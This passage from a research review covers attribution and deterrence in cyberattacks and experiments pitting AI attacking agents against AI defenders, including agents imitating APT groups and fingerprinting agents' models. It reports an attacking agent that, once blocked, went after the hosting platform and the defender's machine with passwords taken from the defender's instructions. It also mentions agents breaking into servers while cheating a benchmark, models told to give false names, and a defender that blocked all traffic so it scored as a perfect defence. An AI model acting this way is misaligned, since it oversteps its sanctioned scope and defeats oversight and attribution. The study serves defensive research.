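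Something similar could plausibly happen with AI attackers, although this is an inference from the game-theoretic model. If investigators came to expect a matching record in an AI provider's logs, they might doubt their other evidence when they found none. An agent running an open-weight model on its operator's own hardware would never leave such a record.

These results depend on the attackers having some idea of what the defender can detect. A defender that improves its attribution without their knowledge can only benefit.

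### A threshold for retaliation

How sure a defender should be before it retaliates depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Suppose that striking the guilty party is worth 1 and striking an innocent one costs 2. If the suspect is guilty with probability *p*, the average result of striking is

*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2

which is positive only when *p* is above 2/3. In general, the threshold is the cost of a mistake divided by the sum of that cost and the gain from getting it right. If striking an innocent party cost 9, the defender would need to be 90% sure.

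Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, derive a similar threshold for publicly blaming an attacker. In their model, the victim may be unsure whether the attacker is vulnerable, meaning that blame would hurt it. An attacker may be invulnerable because nobody can prove what it did, or because the victim has no suitable way to respond. The victim should assign blame if the probability that the attacker is vulnerable exceeds

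(*C* − *n*)/(*g* + *C*)

where *g* is the gain from blaming a vulnerable attacker, *C* is the cost of blaming an invulnerable one and *n* is the cost of doing nothing. With *g* = 1, *C* = 2 and *n* = 0, the threshold is again 2/3. If criticism from the public makes inaction cost 0.5, it falls to 1/2, so a victim under pressure should act on weaker evidence.

The model also explains why a victim that knows who attacked it may say nothing. When Israel attacked a nuclear facility that Syria was building, Syria did not immediately acknowledge the attack. Edwards and colleagues argue that Syria probably knew who was responsible, but would have looked weak if it had blamed Israel and then done nothing.

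The calculation for retaliation treats the attack as already made, so it leaves out the effect on future attackers. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender can deter more attacks by committing in advance to retaliate in some cases where it would later prefer not to. The defender should not make this commitment for every signal, because once there are fewer attacks, an ambiguous signal is more likely to be a false alarm, and the best policy may be to retaliate less often after it. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), an article for policymakers, they recommend aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and forbearance when it is not.

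A milder response can have a lower threshold. If suspending an account for an hour has a payoff of 0.5 when the suspicion is right and −0.25 when it is wrong, the defender needs to be only one-third sure. But Baliga and colleagues show that adding a weaker weapon can undermine deterrence, because the defender may be tempted to use it when it would otherwise have used a stronger one.

### False flags and borrowed machines

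In a false-flag operation, an attacker makes its work look like someone else's. According to American authorities, the Russian military agency GRU used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, an attacker that can imitate others prefers to imitate those that are aggressive and easy to detect and identify. If a group reliably leaves its own traces, a defender who finds those traces will mostly suspect that group rather than an imitator.

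A false flag can change whether retaliation is worthwhile. Suppose a defender thinks there is a 50% chance that a known group is behind an intrusion and a 50% chance that it is someone else. The defender then finds tools that the group leaves behind in 80% of its intrusions. Its conclusion depends on how often other intruders leave the same tools, whether by coincidence or on purpose. The last column uses the same payoffs as before, a gain of 1 for striking the guilty and a loss of 2 for striking the innocent.

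| How often others leave the group's tools | Probability that the group is guilty | Average result of striking it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | +0.67 |
| 40% | 67% | 0 |
| 50% | 62% | −0.15 |
| 80% | 50% | −0.50 |

The defender should strike if other attackers leave these tools only 10% of the time, but hold back if imitation raises the figure to 50%. A defender that has not noticed the imitation will still be 89% sure that it has identified the attacker, and will strike at an average loss of 0.15. Experiments are needed to measure how well an attacker can imitate a known group.

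When an attacker works through someone else's machine, the defender can correctly identify where the attack is coming from and still harm an innocent party. Suppose the attack comes through a hospital's server. Disabling the server stops the attack, a gain of 1, but also interrupts the hospital's work, a loss of 0.5, so the net gain from disabling the right machine falls to 0.5. If disabling the wrong machine still means a loss of 2, the confidence the defender needs before acting rises from 2/3 to 0.8. If the interruption means a loss of 1 or more, the defender should not disable the server however sure it is.

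The United States nearly made a serious mistake of this kind in 1998, when intruders took sensitive data from military networks. The attacks came from Abu Dhabi, and the Department of Defense at first attributed them to Iraq. Baliga and colleagues recount that the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before investigators traced the intrusions to three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Edwards and colleagues similarly argue that a third party or an accident can break the peace between two rivals if the victim blames its rival, which then has reason to attack.

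### Applying the models to AI agents

These models were developed with states, hackers and employees in mind, so applying them to AI agents is an inference. Deterrence requires an attacker that the likely consequences could dissuade. Edwards and colleagues prove that, in their model, an attacker that blame cannot hurt will always attack, even if the victim gets better at attribution.

An agent that breaks into a server when no operator intends an attack may be in much the same position. The system cheating on a benchmark in the earlier example could be one. A threat of punishment might persuade operators in general to supervise their agents more closely, but an operator that does not know about an attack cannot call it off. The agent itself might stop if it read a warning and its instructions gave it a reason to, but a defender could not count on this. Resets would still remove the agent's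 access, although it might keep breaking in long after a self-interested attacker would have given up.

Agents like this could also make deliberate attackers harder to deter. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, a party that attacks at every opportunity draws suspicion away from everyone else. If stray agents often broke into servers, a company might blame one of them for a criminal's intrusion, and criminals would have less to fear. Treating the agents' intrusions as false alarms leads to the same conclusion, since more false alarms also weaken deterrence.

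In FlipIt, the share of time each player holds the resource depends on the ratio of their move rates. If automation made both sides a hundred times faster, the defender would make 200 resets a day against 100 break-ins and still hold the server 75% of the time. But if each reset still cost the equivalent of an hour of control, the resets would cost far more than holding the server is worth. To keep the same payoff, the defender would have to cut the cost of a reset to the equivalent of 36 seconds of control. Only experiments can show how fast AI attackers and defenders are. Even if the defender kept up, holding the server 75% of the time might not be enough against an agent that can copy a database in a few minutes.

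Faster responses also leave less time to update beliefs. In the earlier example with three suspects, the defender put the probability that the intruder was a thief at 0.70 after it harvested credentials. An automated system with a threshold of 2/3 would have retaliated at that point. If it had waited until the intruder searched for benchmark files, the probability would have fallen to 0.29 and the system would have held back. Waiting is also risky, since a real thief could have used the time to copy the data.

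An automated response resembles the advance commitments that Baliga and colleagues study, which they compare to giving military commanders authority to retaliate without asking civilian leaders first. A company could programme its system to retaliate only when the evidence is clear, which might deter attackers that know about the rule. But an attacker that can easily test the system might learn exactly which traces trigger retaliation. It could then leave those traces in an attack so that the company's system strikes an innocent third party.

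## Experiments that set AI attackers against AI defenders

Automated systems attacked each other's networks and defended their own years before language-model agents existed. In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held the Cyber Grand Challenge on a network with no outside connection. According to *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), the competing systems scanned machines, installed patches and fought each other at machine speed.

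The CAGE challenges, a public series in which researchers build programs to defend a simulated network, later added bystanders. The programs are usually trained by reinforcement learning. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes the first three challenges, two set on a small company network and one on a network of drones. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) describes the fourth, which puts simulated users on the same network as an attacker and a team of defenders. A user occasionally falls for a phishing message, which lets the attacker into a random machine. The defenders lose points when users cannot reach the services they need, including when a defender mistakes a user for an intruder and cuts off their access.

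The rules fix what these users do, and the defender never has to work out what they want. The scores also depend on the quality of the simulator. *CybORG++* (2024) lists faults in the second challenge: some of the defender's actions did not work as intended, only certain attacks reliably changed the score, and some break-ins were invisible to the defender. A program trained there may have learned to cope with these faults as much as with the attacker.

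### Contests between teams of agents

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) asked whether language-model agents are better at attacking or defending. They ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for security exercises. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to break into the other team's machine while protecting their own. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running on Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had the administrator password for its machine, while the attacking agent had only its target's address.

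With two teams in each match, there were 46 chances to attack and 46 to defend.

| Outcome | Number out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained initial access | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one weakness | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a weakness and all services stayed up | 11 | 23.9% |
| As above, and nobody broke in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders patched a weakness more often than attackers gained access (p = 0.019), but this advantage disappears once defenders also have to keep their services running. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the weakness, such as those for remote login, and broke something that had been working. In eight of the 11 matches that produced a winner, neither team captured a flag (a marked file that proves a successful break-in), so the team whose services had stayed up longer won. In the last match, both defenders patched a weakness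 but scored 0 and 50 out of 200 for uptime.

Balassone and colleagues present their results as evidence against the claim that AI favours attackers, but the sample is too small to show much either way. Their 95% confidence interval for the gap between the rates of initial access and complete defence runs from 3.6 percentage points in the defender's favour to 29.7 in the attacker's, so a large attacking advantage remains possible. The rates are also hard to compare. One patch counts as a defensive success even if other weaknesses remain, and even the strictest measure of defence counts cases where the opposing attacker failed to find a way in. People also sometimes had to redirect the agents, so the matches were not fully autonomous.

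### AI defenders on cyber ranges

Several of the same researchers then turned to cyber ranges, which are closed networks for practising attack and defence. Most ranges are static, meaning nothing on them responds to an attack. In April 2026 Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reported that attacking agents succeeded in 41–100% of cases on static ranges, and that adding an AI defender cut their success rate to 0–55%.

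On MHBench, an open-source cyber range, an attacker running on Claude Opus 4.6 captured 67 of 164 flags (41%) across eight networks. The researchers then added defenders to two of these networks and allowed 60 minutes for each run.

| Defence | Flags captured on the 6-machine network | Flags captured on the 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender protecting one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
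| A separate defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender in control of every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The headline range of 0–55% excludes the defenders that protected a single machine. The attacker still captured 60–70% of the flags against those defenders. In one of those runs, it captured 21 flags, one more than with no defender.

On the 30-machine network, the attacker captured no flags because the defenders blocked incoming traffic before it could establish itself. This also made every server unreachable, but it counted as a perfect defence because only captured flags affected the score. A company that did the same would probably cut off its own customers, and the tactic would have lost points under the uptime scoring in the earlier contests.

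Two further exercises came from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs such training for governments and armed forces. In both, the defender had a 30-minute head start, full documentation of the network and the administrator passwords.

The enterprise scenario imitates a technology company with about 20 machines. With no defender, the attacker took control of 11 of the 13 machines it found in 4 hours 11 minutes. When a defender running on Claude Opus 4.6 was added, it changed the company's passwords but left the factory password on the monitoring system. The attacker got into that system and found a log of the defender's commands, including a new administrator password. The attack took 12 hours 9 minutes and captured only six machines, but the attacker still took over the system that managed the company's accounts. Six machines is 55% of 11, which is presumably where the top of the headline range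 comes from.

The military scenario covers a healthcare provider and a government agency with about 15 machines in total. The attacker took over the undefended network after about 48 hours spread over several sessions. When Opus 4.6 defended the network, the attacker captured nothing. The defender detected it after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. The researchers ended the run after 6 hours 53 minutes.

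This comparison overstates the defender's effect, because the attacker had far longer on the undefended network. In its first session there, which lasted 4 hours 10 minutes, it took over only three machines. Taking over none in seven hours on the defended network is still a better result for the defender, but the difference is much smaller than that between all the machines and none.

The researchers also tested alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own hardware, as the defender. In the military scenario it kept the attacker to zero, even though it had put its firewall rules on its own machine and was watching the wrong part of the network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute this result mainly to existing strong passwords and limits on login attempts. Because alias2-mini did as well as Opus 4.6 while hardly affecting the attacker's route, it is difficult to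 say how much Opus 4.6 contributed to the zero in its own test.

In the enterprise scenario, alias2-mini detected the attacker in about 20 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took two hours. But alias2-mini then left the original passwords unchanged and locked itself out in the fourth hour. The attacker took over 11 machines, the same number as with no defender. This result is also well outside the headline range.

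### A check between the model and the network

A defending agent that can lock out its own side should probably not have direct control of the network. In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) let a language model investigate an alert but not act on it. The model must end with a report in a fixed format. Ordinary code then checks that the report contains the required fields and that the requested action is permitted. The system blocks a connection only after the report passes these checks.

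The researchers ran 18 trials of the same attack, modelled on the DarkSide ransomware campaign. Their testbed emulated the attack, so only the defender was an AI. In 13 trials, the defending system contained the attack at the first machine, and no files left the network. In four, the model's report failed validation. In the last, the model submitted a valid report that it had not confirmed an attack, and the system took no action. In each of these five trials, the attacker reached seven machines and took four files.

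GPT-5.2 contained all six of its attacks, Claude 3.5 Haiku five of six and GPT-4o mini two of six. Some of the failures had more to do with how the model submitted its reports than with its judgement. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku produced eight reports along the way but left the report out of its final answer, so the system ignored all eight. The system accepts only a report in the final answer because the model may have revised its conclusion after an earlier one.

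In the successful trials, the first block came 26 to 76 seconds after the first prompt to the model, not counting the time needed to raise the alert. Speed mattered because an attack could be over within minutes. The model had to look for the connection through which the attacker controlled its software in half of the trials, and for stolen data leaving the network in the other half. GPT-4o mini failed all three of its trials on stolen data, which lasted less than four minutes on average. Scheduled resets, as in FlipIt, would rarely interrupt an attack that short.

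In one trial, a web server had two connections to the same outside address, one belonging to the legitimate monitoring system and the other to the attacker. The defender's model told them apart by program and port, and the system blocked only the attacker's connection. Blocking the whole address would have disabled the monitoring too.

But every trial contained an attack, so the experiments cannot show how often the system would block harmless activity, as Barbieri and colleagues acknowledge. That rate matters a great deal on a shared system, where most agents are presumably not attackers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent in 1,000 is an intruder, and a defender blocks 99% of intruders and 1% of harmless agents. It will then block about ten harmless agents for every intruder.

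### Simulated users as a third party

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when harmless users share a network with an attacker. The cyber range had 37 virtual machines. The simulated users sent emails, opened files and used internal websites, and a simulated administrator sometimes logged in to other machines and ran commands, which an intruder might also do. The attacker was Lore, a program that combines machine learning with hand-written rules. It had two hours per run.

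The defender received alerts without being told who had caused them. It could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network. Each machine had ratings from 1 to 5 for the confidentiality and integrity of its data and for its availability. The defender would lose 8 points for every time step in which the attacker controlled a machine rated 4 on all three, 4 if the defender had shut it down and 2 if the defender had cut it off.

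The researchers compared a fixed rule, which responded to every alert, with two defenders trained by reinforcement learning. One had trained on alerts that were always accurate, and the other on alerts that included some errors. Five people with experience of analysing logs also did the task. Lore either headed straight for the payroll server or explored the network more randomly. The table gives the average total cost, where lower is better.

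| Defender | Direct attacker, no users | Direct attacker, with users | Exploring attacker, with users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,904 | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule | 4,721 | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Trained on accurate alerts | 6,307 | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Trained on alerts with errors | 3,214 | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | not tested | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Against the direct attacker, adding users roughly doubled the cost of the fixed rule and of the defender trained on accurate alerts. Most of the increase came from shutting down or isolating machines after false alarms. The defender trained with errors did better because it acted less often, but its cost still rose by about 80%. Doing nothing had a lower cost than any of the automated defences.

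The users also unintentionally helped the attacker. Against the fixed rule and the defender trained on accurate alerts, the direct attacker did more damage when users were present. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that the attacker gained time while the defender was busy with false alarms. In the deterrence model of Baliga and colleagues, bystanders help an attacker in a different way, by drawing suspicion.

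The human defenders let the direct attacker do somewhat more damage than the automated defenders did, but they disrupted far less of the network. Against the exploring attacker, their total cost was about a third of the best automated defender's. The difference is large, but the exact figures mean little because only two people faced the exploring attacker and three faced the direct one. The results suggest that the automated defenders were weakest at recognising activity they should leave alone. None of them was a language model, so a language-model defender might do better or worse.

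### Birds, civilian drones and disguised intruders

*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) studied mistaken identity with language models on both sides, in a simulated airspace rather than a computer network. Four defending drones tried to stop two or four intruders from reaching a protected area within 40 seconds. The researchers compared three ways of organising the defenders. In the first, a single model commanded the whole team. In the second, each defender had its own model and the team shared out tasks by auction. In the third, each defender chose for itself.

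Each run set one of these three kinds of defending team against one intruding team, so this was a two-sided contest like the others. The intruders got through in 15% of runs against the auction team, 32% against the commander and 29% against the independent defenders. These figures exclude runs in which one compromised defender reported a false position for an intruder. The commander accepted at least one false report in 55 of 60 such runs.

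In a smaller set of runs, with five starting positions for each type of team, the researchers added three third parties, a bird and two civilian drones, which flew towards the protected area much as the intruders did. The models received each object's position and velocity and a picture of it. A defender that collided with a third party was lost. Teams using GPT-6.1 Sol, the stronger of two models, lost no defenders this way. Each team using the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost between three and five of its 20.

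The researchers then replaced the intruders' pictures with pictures of real drones built from stuffed birds. In a final set of runs, they also added a sentence to the prompt warning that some intruders might be disguised as birds. The results for GPT-6.1 Sol were as follows.

| Team | Ordinary pictures | Disguised as birds | Disguised, with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | ignored 1%, destroyed 20 of 20 | ignored 59%, destroyed 4 of 20 | ignored 0%, destroyed 14 of 20 |
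| Commander | ignored 16%, destroyed 14 of 20 | ignored 61%, destroyed 2 of 20 | ignored 25%, destroyed 14 of 20 |

"Ignored" here means the share of the model's decisions about intruders that left them without a pursuer or gave pursuing them no value. The disguise was not very good, since two of the four pictures showed the drone in somebody's hand and the intruders often flew faster than any bird in the simulation could. The models were given the speeds and could have used them to see through the disguise. In four of the five teams they took some account of speed, but even there they ignored or gave low priority to many of the fast intruders.

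The warning had much the same effect as adding a missing explanation to the list in the earlier example with three suspects. GPT-6.1 Sol could use the evidence once the prompt mentioned the possibility of a disguise. However, the warning described the exact trick the intruders were using, which a defender would seldom know in advance. The warning also did little for the cheaper model, the Gemini commander, which still ignored intruders in 42% of its decisions.

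The simulation also paused while a model generated its answer. GPT-6.1 Sol typically took 5.7 seconds to answer, while each team in the game made a new decision every second. Without the pauses, a correct identification might often have come too late.

### Limits of the designs

Every scored run of these experiments from 2025 and 2026 included an attacker whose goal the researchers had chosen in advance. The defenders could succeed by patching machines or blocking addresses, which works in much the same way whatever the attacker's goal is. The results are therefore better evidence of whether an AI can defend a network than of whether it can work out who else is on it and why they are there.

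The experiments used few models. All the agents in the contests ran on one version of Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every defended run on the cyber ranges. When the same model plays both sides, they may share blind spots, and the defender may find the attacker's choices unusually easy to anticipate. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also say that their attacker made a lot of noise despite instructions to be stealthy, so a quieter one would probably be harder to detect. They report only one run for each pairing of defender and scenario in the CYBER RANGES exercises, although they say that results vary from run to run.

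Some of the researchers have a commercial interest in the results. Alias Robotics, whose staff led the work on the cyber ranges and took part in the contests, develops CAI, the harness used in both studies. The paper on the contests ends by urging defenders to adopt such tools and recommends CAI by name. Three of the researchers on the cyber-range study work for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the two professional exercises. Both papers report embarrassing failures, which counts in their favour. But outsiders cannot easily repeat the work, because Hack The Box closed its contest platform in June 2025 and the CYBER RANGES scenarios are not public, although MHBench is available to them.

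Few experiments seem to include a third party. Nyberg and colleagues found only a handful of earlier studies that had both trained and tested learning defenders on realistic networks, all with fewer than ten machines. In one of them, the attacker was the network's only user. The third parties in the newer work are simulated users, birds and civilian drones, all harmless. The CYBER RANGES exercises also contain malware from an imaginary earlier intruder, and defenders removed some of it, but that intruder was no longer active. None of these experiments includes an active AI agent whose aim is unknown to both the attacker and the defender.

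In experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, when defences kept the attacking agent away from its targets, it unexpectedly began to attack the platform hosting the exercise and the defender's machine. In one run where the two agents shared a computer, the attacker found administrator passwords in the defender's instructions and used them to get past the defences. The researchers put the agents on separate machines and told the attacker which systems were off limits. They could do this because they were running the agent and had its logs. The owner of a commercial cloud platform would have seen an attack from one of its customers' machines, with no sign that it had begun as an exercise.

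## Experiments on recognising an AI attacker by its methods

Analysts usually use ATT&CK, a public catalogue run by the American non-profit MITRE, to match an intruder's techniques with those of a known group. It gives each technique a number (guessing passwords is T1110) and records which techniques each of more than 140 groups has used. An analyst reconstructs the intruder's actions from telemetry, labels each with a technique and looks for the group whose techniques match most closely.

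Malware, internet addresses and the timing of a campaign are also evidence, but attackers can reuse each other's tools and disguise their location. Rani and Shukla (2025) explain in *AURA* that researchers have turned to attackers' techniques because these tend to change more slowly.

Attributing an attack by its methods assumes that a group keeps to its habits and that other groups have different ones. This assumption was already unreliable before AI agents, because many groups use the same attack software. Agents could make it less reliable still, either by copying a group's habits on request or by bringing their own habits to every intrusion.

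### One model imitating five groups

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) looked for both effects. An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a skilled attacker, often working for a state, that tries to stay in a network for a long time. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 imitate five APT groups and wrote each agent's instructions from the group's ATT&CK page.

The agents attacked the enterprise and military networks from CYBER RANGES used in the earlier experiments. There were 20 runs, one for each combination of group, network and defender model. The defender ran on Opus 4.6 in half of the runs and on alias2-mini in the other half. It again had a 30-minute head start, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours.

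The table shows the results on the enterprise network. The last column gives the share of the agent's techniques that also appear in the profile of the group it was imitating.

| Group imitated | Linked to | Machines taken from Opus 4.6 | Machines taken from alias2-mini | Techniques in the group's profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | Russian military intelligence | 6 | 12 | 32 of 45 (71%) |
| APT29 | Russian foreign intelligence | 3 | 6 | 33 of 41 (80%) |
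| APT41 | China | 4 | 11 | 27 of 42 (64%) |
| APT44 | Russian military intelligence | 2 | 10 | 25 of 42 (60%) |
| Lazarus | North Korea | 8 | 10 | 21 of 38 (55%) |

Balassone and colleagues count all 10 enterprise runs as compromises and all 10 military runs as successful defences or stalemates. They define a compromise as taking over the system that manages the organisation's accounts, or taking at least three machines. But they count one enterprise run as a compromise even though the agent imitating APT44 took only two machines from Opus 4.6, both firewalls. The same agent also took two machines in a military run after the defender's session had ended, and they count that run as a defence.

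Still, the choice of network mattered far more than the choice of group. Balassone and colleagues attribute this difference to the barriers between parts of the military network. The experiment cannot confirm that explanation because it used only two networks, which also differ in many other ways.

### How convincing the imitations were

A match of 55–80% is the share of the agent's techniques that appear in its assigned profile, not the share of the profile that the agent reproduced. If an agent uses 10 techniques and 7 of them are in a profile of 50, the match is 70%, but the agent has used only 14% of the group's known techniques. Across the 20 runs, the agents used between 4% and 34% of the techniques in their assigned profiles that were possible on these networks.

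The figures also compare each agent only with the group it was imitating. Many groups share techniques, so the agent imitating APT28 might have matched APT29's profile equally well. All 20 agents had a profile, so there is no baseline agent without one.

All the agents began by scanning the network, looking for services and guessing passwords, steps that suit almost any goal. Balassone and colleagues found differences later on, and named one technique as characteristic of each of three groups. For APT28, it was logging in with stolen password hashes, which are scrambled passwords that some systems accept in place of the real ones. But the same technique appears in their records of runs that imitated APT41, APT44 and Lazarus. The technique they associated with APT29 also appears in a run that imitated APT44.

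The agents also lacked other features of the real groups. None wrote its own malware, encrypted its command channel or tried to remove its traces. An analyst who expected this from APT29, which is known for stealth, might have become suspicious.

Balassone and colleagues argue that people could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups, but also that the agents' behaviour was too generic to look much like any of them. They did not ask any analysts to identify the attackers, so neither claim has been tested directly. The imitation would probably work best on an analyst who already suspected a particular group, perhaps for political reasons, and only checked whether the evidence fitted. An analyst who compared all five groups would have much less reason to choose one over the others.

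That is enough to make false flags easier, because giving an agent a group's public profile as instructions takes little skill. Imitation could therefore become more common, which would make a group's usual traces weaker evidence that the group itself was responsible.

The researchers ran each combination only once, and every attacker used the same model. That model also drafted the reports that matched logged actions to techniques, although a person checked them. The paper declares no competing interests, but Alias Robotics and CYBER RANGES again supplied the software and the networks, and they employ several of the researchers.

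### Language models as attribution analysts

Security teams have more reports than they can read, and several researchers have tested whether language models could do some of the matching. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 350 real reports averaging about 3,000 words each. The models correctly named the group each report was about 87–89% of the time. This is easier than attribution, because the report's writer has already decided who was responsible. Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced the figure to 82–84%, and further training reduced it to 68–80%.

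The models did worse when they had to recall facts about a group from its name and a short description, naming the right country 70–78% of the time. An analyst who relied on them would sometimes blame the wrong state even after identifying the right group.

Mezzi and colleagues also asked each model the same questions ten times, with settings meant to make the answers repeatable. The range of likely scores was up to 2 percentage points wide for reading reports and up to 6 for recalling facts. These ranges are small, but an average score can stay almost the same while the answers about individual reports change.

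An analyst should be able to use a model's confidence to decide when to check its answer. Mezzi and colleagues could compare confidence with accuracy only for GPT-4o, where the two differed by an average of 16 percentage points when the model named the group in a report. When it named a group's country, the gap was 19 points, rising to 38 when the prompt included examples. They call the models overconfident, but this measure does not distinguish too much confidence from too little.

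Conflicting evidence can also make a model's attributions inconsistent. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) describes a case in which two sources blamed different groups for what looked like the same campaign. One relied on the names of the attacker's control servers and the other on similarities in the malware. The model switched between the two groups within a single answer, and once treated them as one group.

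Rani and Shukla came closer to testing attribution itself. Their system, AURA, searches a library of 2,199 reports for cases that resemble a new attack, then asks a language model to name the group and explain its choice. They tested it on 30 reports published after the models' training data ended. The system received only the techniques, malware, addresses and dates from each report, and could not search the web.

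With GPT-4o, AURA named the right group in 19 cases (63%) and the right country in 26 (87%). The scoring was generous, since AURA had three attempts at each case and needed to be right only once. Its answers were scored against the conclusions of the firms that wrote the reports, so if a firm was wrong, a correct answer from AURA would be marked as an error.

Two of AURA's errors show why an attacker's country is easier to identify than its group. AURA blamed APT29 for an attack by APT28, and Kimsuky for an attack by Lazarus, choosing a group from the right country each time. In the second case, its explanation relied partly on domain names resembling those of a South Korean email service, and an attacker can choose such names freely. GPT-4o gave AURA's explanations high average marks for fluency and coherence, but those marks did not measure correctness.

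Specialised training may help. In *CyLens* (2025), GPT-4o named the right attacker 40% of the time, while a much smaller model trained for security work did so 84% of the time. Most of the general-purpose models in these studies date from 2024, so current ones may do better. But none of the studies tested whether a model could spot one attacker deliberately imitating another, and a system that looks for the closest profile could be easy to fool this way.

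### Shared habits as a clue to the model

In 8 of the 10 enterprise runs in *Synthetic APTs*, the attacker also took over a tool that the company's security staff used to manage its machines, and sent commands through it. This happened with all five groups, though it was in none of the agents' profiles. If Opus 4.6 tends to do this whatever its instructions, the habit could help identify the model even when the imitation hides the operator.

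The experiment cannot show that the habit comes from the model. The tool was already on the network, still protected by preset passwords, and a human intruder might well have used it too. The habit could also come from the harness, which was the same in every run. Researchers would have to test other models and harnesses on the same network to separate these explanations. Other studies from 2026 have compared models, but mostly on different tasks.

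Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, recorded how agents clicked, typed and scrolled while shopping on Amazon or looking up answers on Wikipedia. The most useful clues were the lengths of the pauses between actions. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, set agents small programming tasks to check whether a company was really providing the model it advertised. They recorded, for example, whether an agent tested its work and what it did when a test failed for no good reason.

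In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built honeypot services that require an attacking agent to provide something that helps identify its model before it gets what it is looking for. One service releases passwords only after the visitor has written a note explaining a change to the system. Models word such notes differently and include different details, so a classifier can compare the note with samples from known models.

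To judge how revealing a request is, Pasquini and colleagues use the total variation distance, which measures how much two models' answers differ. Suppose a form asks why the visitor needs access. One model answers "maintenance" 80% of the time and "testing" 20%, while another gives these answers 30% and 70% of the time. The distance between them is

½ × (|0.8 − 0.3| + |0.2 − 0.7|) = 0.5

If both models are equally likely to be visiting, an observer can pick the right one from a single answer 75% of the time. The distance between the models ranges from 0, when they always answer alike, to 1, when their answers never overlap. A routine network scan would score close to 0, so the early steps of an intrusion reveal little about the model or its goal.

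| Study | What the observer sees | Number of models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Actions and pauses on a website | 14 | Average F1 score of 0.75 |
| Wang and colleagues | Full record of programming tasks the observer set | 24 | 91–99% correct |
| Pasquini and colleagues | What an attacker sends to a honeypot | 15 | 90–92% correct |

The F1 score combines how many of a model's sessions the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that model. A perfect score is 1. Pasquini and colleagues also describe an earlier system, Trace, that identified the model family from an attacker's commands in 98% of sessions, but with only seven possible models and a single scenario.

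### When the clues stop working

The harness can change an agent's behaviour so much that a classifier no longer recognises the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a classifier on six models in one harness, and it scored about 0.8 on new sessions in that harness. On sessions in a different harness, it scored between 0.10 and 0.21, roughly the same as guessing. Training on both harnesses restored most of the accuracy, but a defender may not have samples from an attacker's harness.

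*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) found that some pairs of successive actions distinguish one coding agent from another. According to Wang and colleagues, it also found large differences between harnesses running the same model. The honeypot results are more encouraging, because Pasquini and colleagues tested their classifiers on harnesses or types of task absent from the training data. Written text may depend less on the harness than click timing does.

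A defender can also try to identify the harness directly. Pasquini and colleagues did this by testing how long a visitor waited for a slow reply, whether it could run several commands at once, and whether passwords had been hidden from the model. They picked the right harness out of four in 92% of runs.

All these methods need enough activity to analyse. The website classifier scored an average of 0.27 with 10 recorded actions and 0.72 with 100. An intruder that knew what it wanted might finish before taking 100 actions. It might also avoid the honeypot. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attacking agent that recognised 97% of open-source honeypots when its prompt described what to look for, and 19% when it did not.

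The method also works only if the attacker's model is on the defender's list. Wang and colleagues got their main results from a test in which every model was known in advance. In a harder test, they left some models off the list and allowed the system to label sessions "unknown". It then recognised 71–76% of sessions from listed models and wrongly attributed 12–15% of sessions from unlisted models to a listed one. A defender would have to update the list constantly because developers release new models so often.

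An operator can also try to disguise the model. When Lugoloobi and colleagues told shopping agents to follow a fixed procedure, the classifier's score fell from 0.92 to 0.44. Retraining it on agents with those instructions raised the score to 0.96, but a defender would first need to know or guess the instructions.

Some agents say which model they use when a service asks, and the 90–92% accuracy in the honeypot study depends partly on these answers. When Pasquini and colleagues told six models to give false names, the models' writing still provided useful clues to their identity. But the combined method accepts a plausible name before it considers the writing, so a defender who suspected a lie would have to ignore the name. Wang and colleagues did not test what happens when one model deliberately imitates another.

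An imitation that hides the operator might still reveal the model if the defender has suitable samples and the intruder leaves enough evidence. Knowing the model would not identify the operator, but investigators could use it to work out which provider to ask for logs, and planted markers might help them find the account in those logs.

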